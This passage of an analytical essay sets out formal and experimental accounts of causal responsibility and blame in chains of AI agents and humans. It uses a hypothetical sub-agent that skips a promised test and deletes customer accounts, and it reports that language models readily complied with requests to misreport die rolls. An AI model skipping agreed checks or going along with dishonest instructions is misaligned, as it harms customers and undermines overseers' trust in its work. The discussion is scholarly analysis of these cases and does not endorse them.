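Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure on a sepsis simulator. In each round, the AI recommended one of eight treatments and the clinician either accepted it or chose another. The aim was to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them earlier. They varied how much the clinician trusted the AI and generated 100 failed treatments at each level of trust. In these, they found 9,197 single actions for which a different choice by the AI or the clinician would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8.

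Much of this effect often ran through the clinician. At a trust level of 0.6, which the researchers consider high, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation and so no longer decided anything. The path-specific measure was still positive at that point.

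This is good evidence that the new measure tracks who is making the decisions, but weaker evidence about how often effects run through other agents in practice. The "clinician" was a program the researchers had trained on the simulator, and they kept only actions with very large total effects. The right share for a first agent and its sub-agent could be much higher or lower than 40%.

### Splitting the whole effect

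The total effect does not always equal the part that runs through later agents plus the part that runs through the environment, and the duplicate accounts show why. The table gives the effect of three changes on whether the 40 accounts survive, where 1 means that the change saves them.

| Change by the first agent | Total effect | Only the sub-agent's behaviour changes | Only the script changes |
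|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instruction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected script | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the first agent makes both changes, either one alone would have been enough to save the accounts. The parts then add up to 2, although the accounts can be saved only once.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, avoid the double counting with a different formula:

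total effect = effect through later agents − reverse state effect

The reverse state effect is the change in the outcome when we keep everyone's later behaviour as it is in the changed world but return the environment to the course set by the original action. In the bottom row, restoring the faulty script makes no difference because the sub-agent now does the test, so the reverse state effect is 0 and the formula gives 1 = 1 − 0.

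The formula always balances, but it assigns the whole effect in that row to the sub-agent's behaviour and none to the corrected script. A formula that starts with the script instead would assign the whole effect to the script, and its arithmetic would be equally correct. When two safeguards would each have been enough, we cannot determine from causal calculation alone which deserves the credit.

In one simulated treatment, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. Of this effect, 45.6% came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% came from the change in the patient's condition.

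They divided the first part between the two agents with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds across every order in which they could join. For two agents, the AI's score is half of its effect alone plus half of what it adds when the clinician's effect is already present. The two agents' scores always add up to the whole. In a test on 8,728 alternative actions, adding the separate effects of the AI and the clinician gave totals that differed from the combined effect by up to 95%.

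In the example, the researchers suggest that someone might expect the clinician to foresee the effect on the patient but not the responses of an unfamiliar AI. The clinician would then receive 73.5% of the blame, because the AI's responses made up the other 26.5% of the total effect. The decomposition supplies those shares, but excusing the clinician for the AI's responses depends on a separate judgement about what a person should foresee.

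### An agent that only gives instructions

The Shapley scores have an awkward consequence for chains of AI agents. In a second experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a language model to plan for two simulated robots that collected and delivered objects. They made one robot pick up a green object instead of the pink one the planner had chosen. In response, the planner generated an instruction for that robot to deliver the object to the green location, and the robot did so.

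The planner scored zero for its part in the result, and the robot received the entire effect that ran through agents. The planner could change the simulated world only through the robots, so its new instructions make no difference when the method holds the robots' movements fixed. When the method instead lets the robot move as it would have in the changed world, those movements already include its response to the planner.

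An agent that acts only by instructing others therefore always scores zero when this method divides up the effect of someone else's action. If the first agent in the duplicate-accounts case had passed the work to a coordinating agent, which then instructed the sub-agent, the coordinator would get no share, however badly it had worded the instruction. This zero is not evidence that the coordinator had no influence. An investigator could still test for influence by changing the coordinator's instruction in the model and measuring the total effect.

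### What the records cannot settle

All these counterfactual figures depend on an assumption about how random events in the actual world correspond to those in the changed one. Suppose a company runs the sub-agent thousands of times and finds that it skips the test in 10% of runs with the original instruction and 2% with a stricter one. After a failure under the original instruction, the company wants to know whether the stricter instruction would have prevented it.

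The answer is yes with 80% probability if the runs that fail under the stricter instruction are a subset of those that fail under the original, and with certainty if they are entirely different runs. Both possibilities fit the observed rates of 10% and 2%, and more runs of the same kind would not show which is true.

Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that the possible values of each variable have a fixed order and more noise can move the variable only one way along it. In this example, that assumption gives an answer of 80%. They acknowledge that real systems often violate such assumptions. In an experiment with six simulated agents whose true causal model they knew, using the wrong order could produce large errors. Their sepsis results changed little under other orders, but nobody knew the true causal model, so they could only check that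 the results were stable.

An exact Shapley calculation also takes much longer as agents are added, because the number of groups doubles with each one. Ten agents require 1,024 groups. In the robot experiment, the language model took up more than 90% of the time needed to simulate each alternative history. Triantafyllou and colleagues worked with a few agents over a few dozen steps and suggest sampling methods for larger systems. For one first agent and one sub-agent, the calculation is manageable, and it is harder to know how the sub-agent would have behaved on that particular night.

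## How much responsibility each step carries

Even if the company knew everything about the night of the deletion, including what each agent would have done under different circumstances, it would still have to decide how much of the outcome to attribute to the delegation, the approval and the skipped test. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has developed measures for this with several co-authors. The measures first establish whether a step caused the outcome, then assign it a degree of responsibility.

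### Actual causation

Courts often rely on the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives two cases in which this test fails. In one, an arsonist drops a match just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned down the forest, so neither counts as a cause under the test. In the other, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw does not count as a cause under the test.

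Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the analyst change or fix other facts before applying it. In a structural causal model, a step is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The step and the outcome both happened.
- Under some permitted setting of the model's other variables, the outcome depends on the step.
- The description of the step contains nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not qualify.

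Their early version permits changes to other facts, within limits. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a later version, which only permits the analyst to hold other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. There is no set of actual facts we can hold fixed that makes Billy's throw a cause in the same way.

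Agents can easily produce cases like this. Suppose the first agent had also started a backup sub-agent, which would have run the script if the original sub-agent had not. The original sub-agent is then not a cause of the deletion under the but-for test, since the backup would have deleted the accounts anyway. It is still a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, which allows us to hold fixed the fact that the backup stayed idle. With the backup idle, the accounts would not have been deleted without the original sub-agent.

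Whether a factor counts as a cause also depends on the model, since a factor without a variable cannot be a cause. Most people would leave oxygen out of a model of the forest fire and treat it as a background condition. If the company's engineers treat the nightly job the same way, they will find that the agents' steps caused the 40 emails and the job did not. Halpern sees this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people then have to argue about which model is better instead of what "cause" means.

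### Degree of responsibility

Causation is all or nothing, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern compare two elections with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote is decisive, but each is still a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition.

Chockler and Halpern give a cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each winning vote has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

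For the duplicate accounts, we assume that a test run would have exposed the script's fault and that someone would have acted on it. The 40 accounts were then lost because the script was faulty, the first agent delegated the work, the manager approved it and the sub-agent skipped the test. Reversing any one of these on its own would have saved the accounts, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

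The nightly job also gets a degree of 1, because the emails needed it. So do all the earlier steps, including the delegation, which is several links away from any email. The measure therefore does not divide responsibility among the steps in a chain or reduce it with distance. It depends heavily on the assumption about the test. If nobody would have noticed 40 wrong entries in a list of 1,200, skipping the test made no difference and gets a degree of 0.

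Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their "degree of responsibility". A lone voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both get a degree of 1, even though the second voter shares the result with 99 others. They suggest weighting the variables so that larger contributions count for more. In their example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their definition both people have a degree of 1 before weighting, not the 1/2 they report. The weighted formula also gives 1. Weights cannot divide responsibility among the steps of a simple chain either, because removing any one step would have prevented the outcome.

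The measure does divide responsibility when there is redundancy. Suppose the company has two reviewers instead of one manager, and both approve the faulty script. Either reviewer alone could have stopped the script if it needed both approvals, but both would have had to refuse if one approval was enough. The table also shows what happens when both reviewers refuse.

| Company rule | Each approval's degree for the deletion | Each refusal's degree for saving the accounts |
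|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 1 | 1/2 |
| One approval is enough | 1/2 | 1 |

The stricter rule is safer because one careless reviewer cannot let a bad script through, but it gives each reviewer a higher degree of responsibility when something goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern point out that low degrees can indicate fault tolerance. An engineer using them for this purpose has to look at the right-hand column, where 1/2 means that the accounts would have survived a mistake by either reviewer.

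### What each party believed

Degree of responsibility depends only on what happened. To take beliefs into account, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected its action to have:

degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

The probabilities are those held before the action. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But none of them knows who has the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

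Suppose the sub-agent had estimated a 5% chance that the script was faulty. Running it without a test then has a degree of blame for the wrongful deletion of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The degree of blame for the emails depends on what the sub-agent knew about the nightly job. If its prompt included a description of the job and the fact that it runs on 90% of nights, the degree of blame is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. If the prompt contained nothing about the job and the sub-agent had no way to find out, the degree of blame is 0, because none of the situations it could consider included the emails.

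| Outcome of skipping the test | Degree of responsibility | Blame if it knew of the job | Blame if it could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 accounts deleted | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 40 emails sent | 1 | 0.045 | 0 |

The sub-agent takes the same step in both blame columns, with the same results. The figures are small because a faulty script was unlikely, and they are not shares of a total. The manager's degree of blame for the deletion is smaller still. If the manager made the same estimate about the script and thought there was a 10% chance that the sub-agent would skip the promised test, it is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

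Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the agent could have found out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor sincerely believed the drug was safe, but only because he had not read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had after reading them. Likewise, if the sub-agent could have looked up the company's scheduled jobs with one query, its blame for the emails should arguably be 0.045 even if it never looked. The formula works with either the beliefs an agent had or the beliefs it should have had. Someone has to decide how much checking was reasonable, and this is often the main point of dispute.

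Qi, Schölkopf and Jin go further in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which considers an AI system that decides some cases alone and flags uncertain ones for a human. Suppose the AI gets a case wrong without flagging it, and the human would have got it wrong too. Flagging the case would not have changed the outcome, but the paper still holds the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism responsible, because the AI should always consider that a human might help. By that standard, the sub-agent would be responsible for skipping a test even if nobody would have spotted the errors. This is a reasonable way to judge conduct, but it doesn't measure the conduct's effect on the outcome.

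### Cost and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome, and reduce it if the alternative was costly. They include cost because we do not usually blame Bob for failing to save Tom if saving him would have cost Bob his life. For an action a and an alternative a′, the degree of blameworthiness is:

(increase in the outcome's probability) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

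A negative increase or a negative extra cost counts as zero. The analyst chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The final figure is the highest that any alternative produces.

Skipping the test raised the chance of a wrongful deletion from 0 to 0.05. If N is 100 and testing costs 1 unit more than skipping it, the sub-agent's blameworthiness is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, so the cost barely reduces its blame. If testing meant closing the company's shop for a day, at a cost of 80 units, its blameworthiness would be 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

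A party can be blameworthy for something it did not intend. Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action been unable to affect that outcome. By this test too, the sub-agent did not intend to delete the 40 accounts, since it would presumably have run the script even if the script could not have affected them.

This rough version fails when an agent has two aims. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true, so he would seem to intend neither death. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if they were going to happen anyway, would leave him with no reason to prefer planting the bomb. For Louis, that set contains both deaths. For a sub-agent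 that wanted to free up storage as well as remove duplicates, it could contain the 40 accounts. Applying the definition requires knowing what the agent values. Engineers can't simply look that up in a language model, so they would have to infer it from repeated trials.

### When every party expects the outcome anyway

When one approval is enough to run the script and each of the two reviewers is certain that the other will approve, neither believes that refusing would change anything. Each therefore has a blameworthiness of 0 by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note a similar problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, and suggest also judging the group as if it were a single agent, though they leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. Judged this way, the pair of reviewers is blameworthy because together they could have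 stopped the script. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns blame to each reviewer directly. If the script were faulty, each approval would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, so with a 5% chance of a fault, each reviewer's blame is 0.025.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers another solution. On his account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He treats the control condition as met whenever an AI system's program is running correctly, so it concerns control over the action and not over its effects. The belief condition is met in either of two ways:

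- The agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
- The agent believed that some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

Both reviewers are responsible because each meets the condition in the second way. Refusing would not have protected the accounts, but it would have kept that reviewer from being one of the causes of their loss. The sub-agent that could not have known of the nightly job meets the condition for the deletion but not for the emails, because, given what it believed, none of its options could have led to an email.

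Beckers also rejects Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, and one of his counterexamples applies to permissions. Suppose the first agent gives a sub-agent permission to delete accounts. A backup sub-agent, which already has that permission, is to delete them only if the other does not try to. The other does nothing, so the backup deletes the accounts. Under the later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, granting the unused permission is part of a cause of the deletion. The reason is that if the first agent had withheld the permission and the sub-agent had tried to delete the accounts anyway, the backup would have stayed idle and the accounts would have survived. That seems a poor reason to blame the first agent for the deletion.

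Beckers prefers a definition on which a cause must be a necessary part of a set of actual facts that was enough to bring about the outcome. There must also be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same route. The unused permission is not a cause under this definition, because the second sub-agent's action was enough without it.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which combines how much the action raised the chance of the outcome with how much it raised the agent's chance of causing it. Suppose one reviewer approves nearly everything, the other approves almost nothing, and both approve the faulty script. If one approval is enough, the lenient reviewer is more responsible, because that reviewer expected the other to refuse and their own approval to be decisive. If the script needs both approvals, the strict reviewer is more responsible, because the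 lenient one would probably have approved anyway. Beckers reports that experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado found the same reversal in people's judgements of typical and atypical behaviour.

### How people judge humans and AI systems

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the 1/(k + 1) measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. Chains that include an AI system are a harder test of whether formal measures match intuition.

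*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with participants from the UK and the US, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI system contribute to hacking bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The ratings did not have to add up to 100. The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself.

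| Story | Mean causality rating, user | Mean causality rating, AI |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

In all three stories, participants gave the higher responsibility rating to whichever party had chosen the hacking. Distance from the harm alone doesn't explain this, because the AI carries out the hack in every story and is always closer to the harm than the user. In the top row, the user's mean blame rating was also higher, at 87 against 47 for the AI.

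The third study swapped the roles. When an AI ordered a human to hack the accounts, participants rated the human above 80 for causality and the AI below 60. So when both parties knowingly took part, participants held the human more responsible, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. They contrast their result with an experiment by Cheung and colleagues, in which both parties were human and participants generally saw the one who carried out the act as the cause. But autonomy cannot be the whole explanation, because the causality ratings did not change significantly when the AI could choose its own goal as well as its method.

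In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, participants gave the tool a higher causality rating than the model, 78 against 69. They rated the user's causality at 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system, although the user did the same thing in both versions. The comparison between versions is weaker than a randomised one because the two groups came from separately recruited studies and their average ages differed by almost eight years.

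The fourth study added the company that had developed the AI. Participants rated the developer as highly causal. Ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. The preprint's results paragraph for this study repeats the one for the fifth, so the statistical support for these findings is hard to judge. All five studies concern a deliberate crime, whereas nobody in the duplicate-accounts case meant to harm a customer.

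### What people do when they can delegate

Experiments on behaviour show why it matters whether indirectness counts as an excuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a paper in *Nature*, asked participants to report die rolls that only they could see, and paid more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a machine that reported for them. In two studies with 597 and 801 participants, the share who were honest depended on the kind of instruction:

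- about 95% when they reported the rolls themselves
- about 75% when they specified what the machine should report for each roll
- about 50% when they chose example data to train it
- about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

People arranged for false reports more often the less explicitly they had to ask for them. The scoring may explain part of the last figure, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

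Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people giving instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But about half of the human agents refused a request to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

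People also exploit human intermediaries. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could appoint someone to decide how much money to give away. They tended to choose whoever would give least. People may not penalize someone for delegating. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants facing a language model's decision were about as generous when another person had chosen to delegate the decision as when the model had been assigned at random.

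### Whether distance reduces responsibility

None of the formal measures includes the causal distance between a step and its outcome. Indirect effects often score lower because the outcome was less likely, the party knew less about it, or it was harder to avoid. If a step leads to harm through five links that each hold 90% of the time, it has about a 59% chance of causing the harm. It is as blameworthy as a step that leads to the same harm through a single link with a 59% chance, if whoever took the step knew the odds.

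Someone who thinks that distance matters in itself could reply that these measures rest on intuition too. Chockler and Halpern say that a definition of responsibility can only be more or less useful, not right or wrong, and that one test is how well it captures our intuitions. If people feel less responsible for what they bring about through others, perhaps a good measure should reflect that.

The experiments give this reply little support. Carro and Lagnado's participants did not consistently blame the more distant party less, and they blamed a distant user heavily for ordering a crime. Where distant parties were blamed less, much of the reduction came from their not having chosen the harmful method, which the formal measures can represent through knowledge and intention. The measures cannot represent the apparent fall in the user's rating when the story split the AI into two components.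 But it would be strange for a user to become less responsible because the same system was described as two components instead of one.

A discount for distance would also reward the behaviour Köbis and colleagues observed, because someone who wanted a dishonest result could lower their responsibility by giving an agent a vague goal and letting it choose the method. A discount for ignorance has a similar weakness if it depends only on what a party knew, because a company could reduce its agents' blame by leaving the nightly job out of their prompts. The better standard is what each party would have known after reasonable checks. By that standard, the sub-agent may bear no blame for the emails, while an engineer who knew of the job and left it out of the prompt may bear a good deal.

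## Outcomes for which no single party is responsible

Suppose the person who set up the nightly job left the company years ago, nobody involved in the deletion had reason to look for the job, and everyone made the checks one could reasonably expect. Forty customers would still receive emails about closed accounts, but no party would have fallen short. When each party is judged separately, all of them can be excused. An outcome for which no single party is responsible is called a responsibility gap, and philosophers disagree about whether AI creates such gaps and whether they matter.

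### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn create gaps of this kind. He starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals pass control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Occasionally neither is responsible, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

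According to Matthias, learning machines will make such cases common. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The programmer of a learning machine does not write the rules it ends up following and cannot check them for errors.
3. Those rules depend increasingly on the environment in which the machine works, which the programmer cannot predict.
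4. The machine has to go on learning while in use, so it will make mistakes while in use.
5. Often nobody can supervise it, because it is too fast, has better information than its operator, or works where no expert is available.
6. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
7. Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

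In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to passenger traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it went into use.

Line 2 fits an agent built on a language model well, since nobody can tell from the model's parameters whether it will skip a test run. Line 4 fits less well. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a task and only its prompt changes, so a company can test the same model it will use, whereas the lift's manufacturer could not test the lift in the form it would later take. Line 5 was false in the duplicate-accounts case, because the manager could have insisted on seeing the test run's list before approving the real run. Line 6 is doubtful in that case, since a database administrator could probably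 have removed the duplicates without an agent.

### Denying the gap or living with it

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies by whether they deny that gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or accept them and worry. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that they exist. He disagrees with both the pessimists who want to cut back or halt AI systems because of the gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it, since both assume that technology has opened one. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe his alternative as a forward-looking, corrective kind of responsibility. In the case of the nightly job, this could mean that the engineers who can add a check on mass closures are responsible for adding it, even if none of them was at fault that night.

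One can also deny the gap by tracing the harm to an earlier decision. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning of the danger, but he treats this as a separate matter. He also dismisses statistics because good performance by most lifts does not guarantee that any one lift will avoid errors. This is the weakest part of his argument, since degrees of blame require only probabilities. If a company knows that its sub-agents skip the test in 10% of runs and still lets them delete records, it has knowingly taken a risk, even though it cannot predict which run will fail. The gap then shrinks to harms from risks that nobody could have discovered with reasonable checks, or that were worth taking, and such harms also occur without AI.

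Peter Königs, another philosopher, doubts that a gap would be much of a problem. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary of this position, existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways of spreading the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But he worries that the more a society relies on learning machines, the more harms fall outside its rules on blame and liability. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome, and that enabling them is one of the advantages of autonomous machines. That argument helps little with the duplicate accounts, because nobody in that case faced a tragic choice.

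Königs's position is persuasive about money. The 40 customers may also want an explanation and some assurance that it won't happen again, but the company can provide both without finding anyone to blame. Cases are harder when a company could have arranged its decisions so that somebody was responsible, but did not.

### Responsibility as the power to prevent

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study gaps that come from the design of a decision procedure, whether the parties are humans or machines. They represent the procedure as a tree. One or more parties choose at each branching point, and each path ends in Yes or No. A party is responsible for the outcome if, at some point on the path taken, it had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did.

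Their example is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The President must authorise it, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch alone. Now suppose an enemy attacks and the President gives no order. Nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone. Even if the President had given the order, either officer might have refused.

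Naumov and Tao call a party a dictator at a given point if it can guarantee either outcome from there, which amounts to controlling the outcome in Garrabrant's sense. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every path through it passes a point at which some party, not necessarily the same one on each path, is a dictator. In one example, a university dean can decide a question personally or hand it to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote in a secret ballot. No committee member is responsible for the result, because no single vote can guarantee it. The dean is always responsible, even after handing the question over, because the dean could have decided it the other way at the start.

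When every party can see what has already happened, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The "if" direction is easy to prove because a dictator on the path could have forced the other outcome, so someone is always responsible.

For the other direction, any path through a procedure without gaps has an earliest point at which some party, say Ann, can guarantee an outcome, say Yes. If she could not also guarantee No at that point, she could steer towards Yes while the others acted so that she never became able to guarantee No. The procedure would then end in Yes, although nobody could have guaranteed No at any point. That would be a gap, so Ann must be able to guarantee both outcomes.

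### When several parties are responsible

By this definition, the first agent, the manager and the sub-agent are all responsible for the wrongful deletion, since each could have prevented it alone. Naumov and Tao (2025) say in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that a procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if two or more parties can be responsible for the same outcome. They consider this undesirable because each party can blame another and people who expect others to act may do nothing.

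In their example from American legislation, Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

Naumov and Tao prove that when parties take turns and see all earlier moves, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion. If there are just two parties, one must be a dictator from the start, because each can try to become the first dictator and one player always has a winning strategy in a two-player game of that kind. With three parties, nobody needs to be a dictator at the start. For example, if a first agent can only choose which of two reviewers will decide, and that reviewer then decides alone, there is no initial dictator and only the chosen reviewer is ever responsible.

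However, an elected dictatorship does not always prevent diffusion of responsibility. The American legislative procedure is an elected dictatorship because Congress can either reject a bill or pass it over a veto, but Congress and the President can still share responsibility.

### Reviewers in a chain of agents

An approval step is useful because neither the agent nor the manager can run a script alone, so neither is a dictator. If a faulty script runs, both are responsible, since the agent could have withheld it and the manager could have refused it. The two-party result implies that a company can remove this diffusion of responsibility only by letting one of them decide without the other, which gives up the benefit of the approval step.

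Adding a second reviewer can also create gaps. In the table, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision before deciding, and the only outcome considered is whether the script runs.

| Company rule | Responsible if the script runs | Responsible if the script does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Both reviewers | Nobody if the first refused; the second if only the second refused |
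| One approval is enough | Nobody if the first approved; the second if only the second approved | Both reviewers |
| One reviewer decides | That reviewer | That reviewer |

Requiring both approvals makes the responsibility gap less harmful, because the gap then arises when the first reviewer refuses and the script stays unused. If one approval is enough, a faulty script can run with nobody responsible. The first reviewer approved it but could not have prevented it from running, because the second might have approved it anyway. This seems too lenient, and Chockler and Halpern's measure instead gives partial responsibility to a reviewer whose approval was not decisive. Some gaps therefore exist only because Naumov and Tao's definition does not allow partial responsibility.

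*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses a real procedure with the same structure as the first row. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the prisoner dies and neither party is responsible, because the board could not have guaranteed clemency and the governor could not overrule the board.

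In other cases, the order of decisions can help ensure that someone is responsible. In a dance competition example, Ann, Bob and Charles must ensure that Ann's costume matches the colour of Bob's or Charles's. If they choose independently and fail, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first, both men are responsible for a mismatch, because either could have copied her. If she chooses last, only she is responsible. An engineer could similarly give the last move to a reviewer who sees everyone else's work and can still correct it.

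### Where the assumptions fail

These theorems assume more knowledge than agents usually have. Naumov and Tao consider a man who must draw either a long or a short straw. He could draw the one he wants, but he cannot tell which it is, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible for drawing the wrong one. They therefore require, when parties lack information, that a responsible party also knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this stricter definition, elected dictatorships still have no gaps if their dictators know how to bring about either outcome, but some other kinds of procedures have no gaps either.

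Under the stricter definition, a manager is excused if they had to choose between two scripts and could not tell which was faulty. The manager who approved the deletion script is not excused, because refusing would have protected the 40 accounts whether or not the script was faulty. But a manager who applied this reasoning every time would approve nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure takes the drawbacks of the alternative into account, whereas Naumov and Tao's does not.

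The equivalence between gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships also holds only for decisions with two outcomes. With three outcomes, such as the company's database ending up clean, damaged or unchanged, a party may be able to prevent any one of them without being able to guarantee any, so a procedure can be free of gaps without having a dictator. A guarantee also allows no exceptions, so an agent that depends on a sub-agent is not responsible for work left undone if the sub-agent fails even once in a thousand runs.

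Even where the assumptions hold, a large system may be too complex to check. Jiang and Naumov prove that testing for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard when a logical formula describes the procedure, even if each party acts only once and in a fixed order. A company can check a procedure with two reviewers using a small table, but the table can grow exponentially with the number of parties.

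### An impossibility theorem

Naumov and Tao leave open the possibility that a better definition would find someone responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that for some systems of humans and AI agents no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They use the word "accountability", but the shares they divide depend on what each party caused and could foresee, which makes them shares of responsibility. They set four conditions, or axioms:

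- Attributability: a party can have a share only if its action affected the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given the party's action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party has a share above a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to systems with a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent, so that each party's behaviour eventually comes back to influence its own. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the chance that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The lowest score among the AI agents in such loops is the system's autonomy. If |C_min| is the number of parties in the smallest loop, no division can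 satisfy all four axioms when the system's autonomy exceeds

1 − 1/|C_min|

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two parties, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop, so attributability gives everyone else a share of zero. The proof relies on its main lemma, which states that nobody in the loop can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 minus the system's autonomy. This caps each party's share. If the caps add up to less than 1, completeness fails. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

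Tibebu and Shemtaga work through a hypothetical trading system whose smallest loop has three parties, and then raise its autonomy.

| System's autonomy | Cap on each share | Total of the three caps | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | None |
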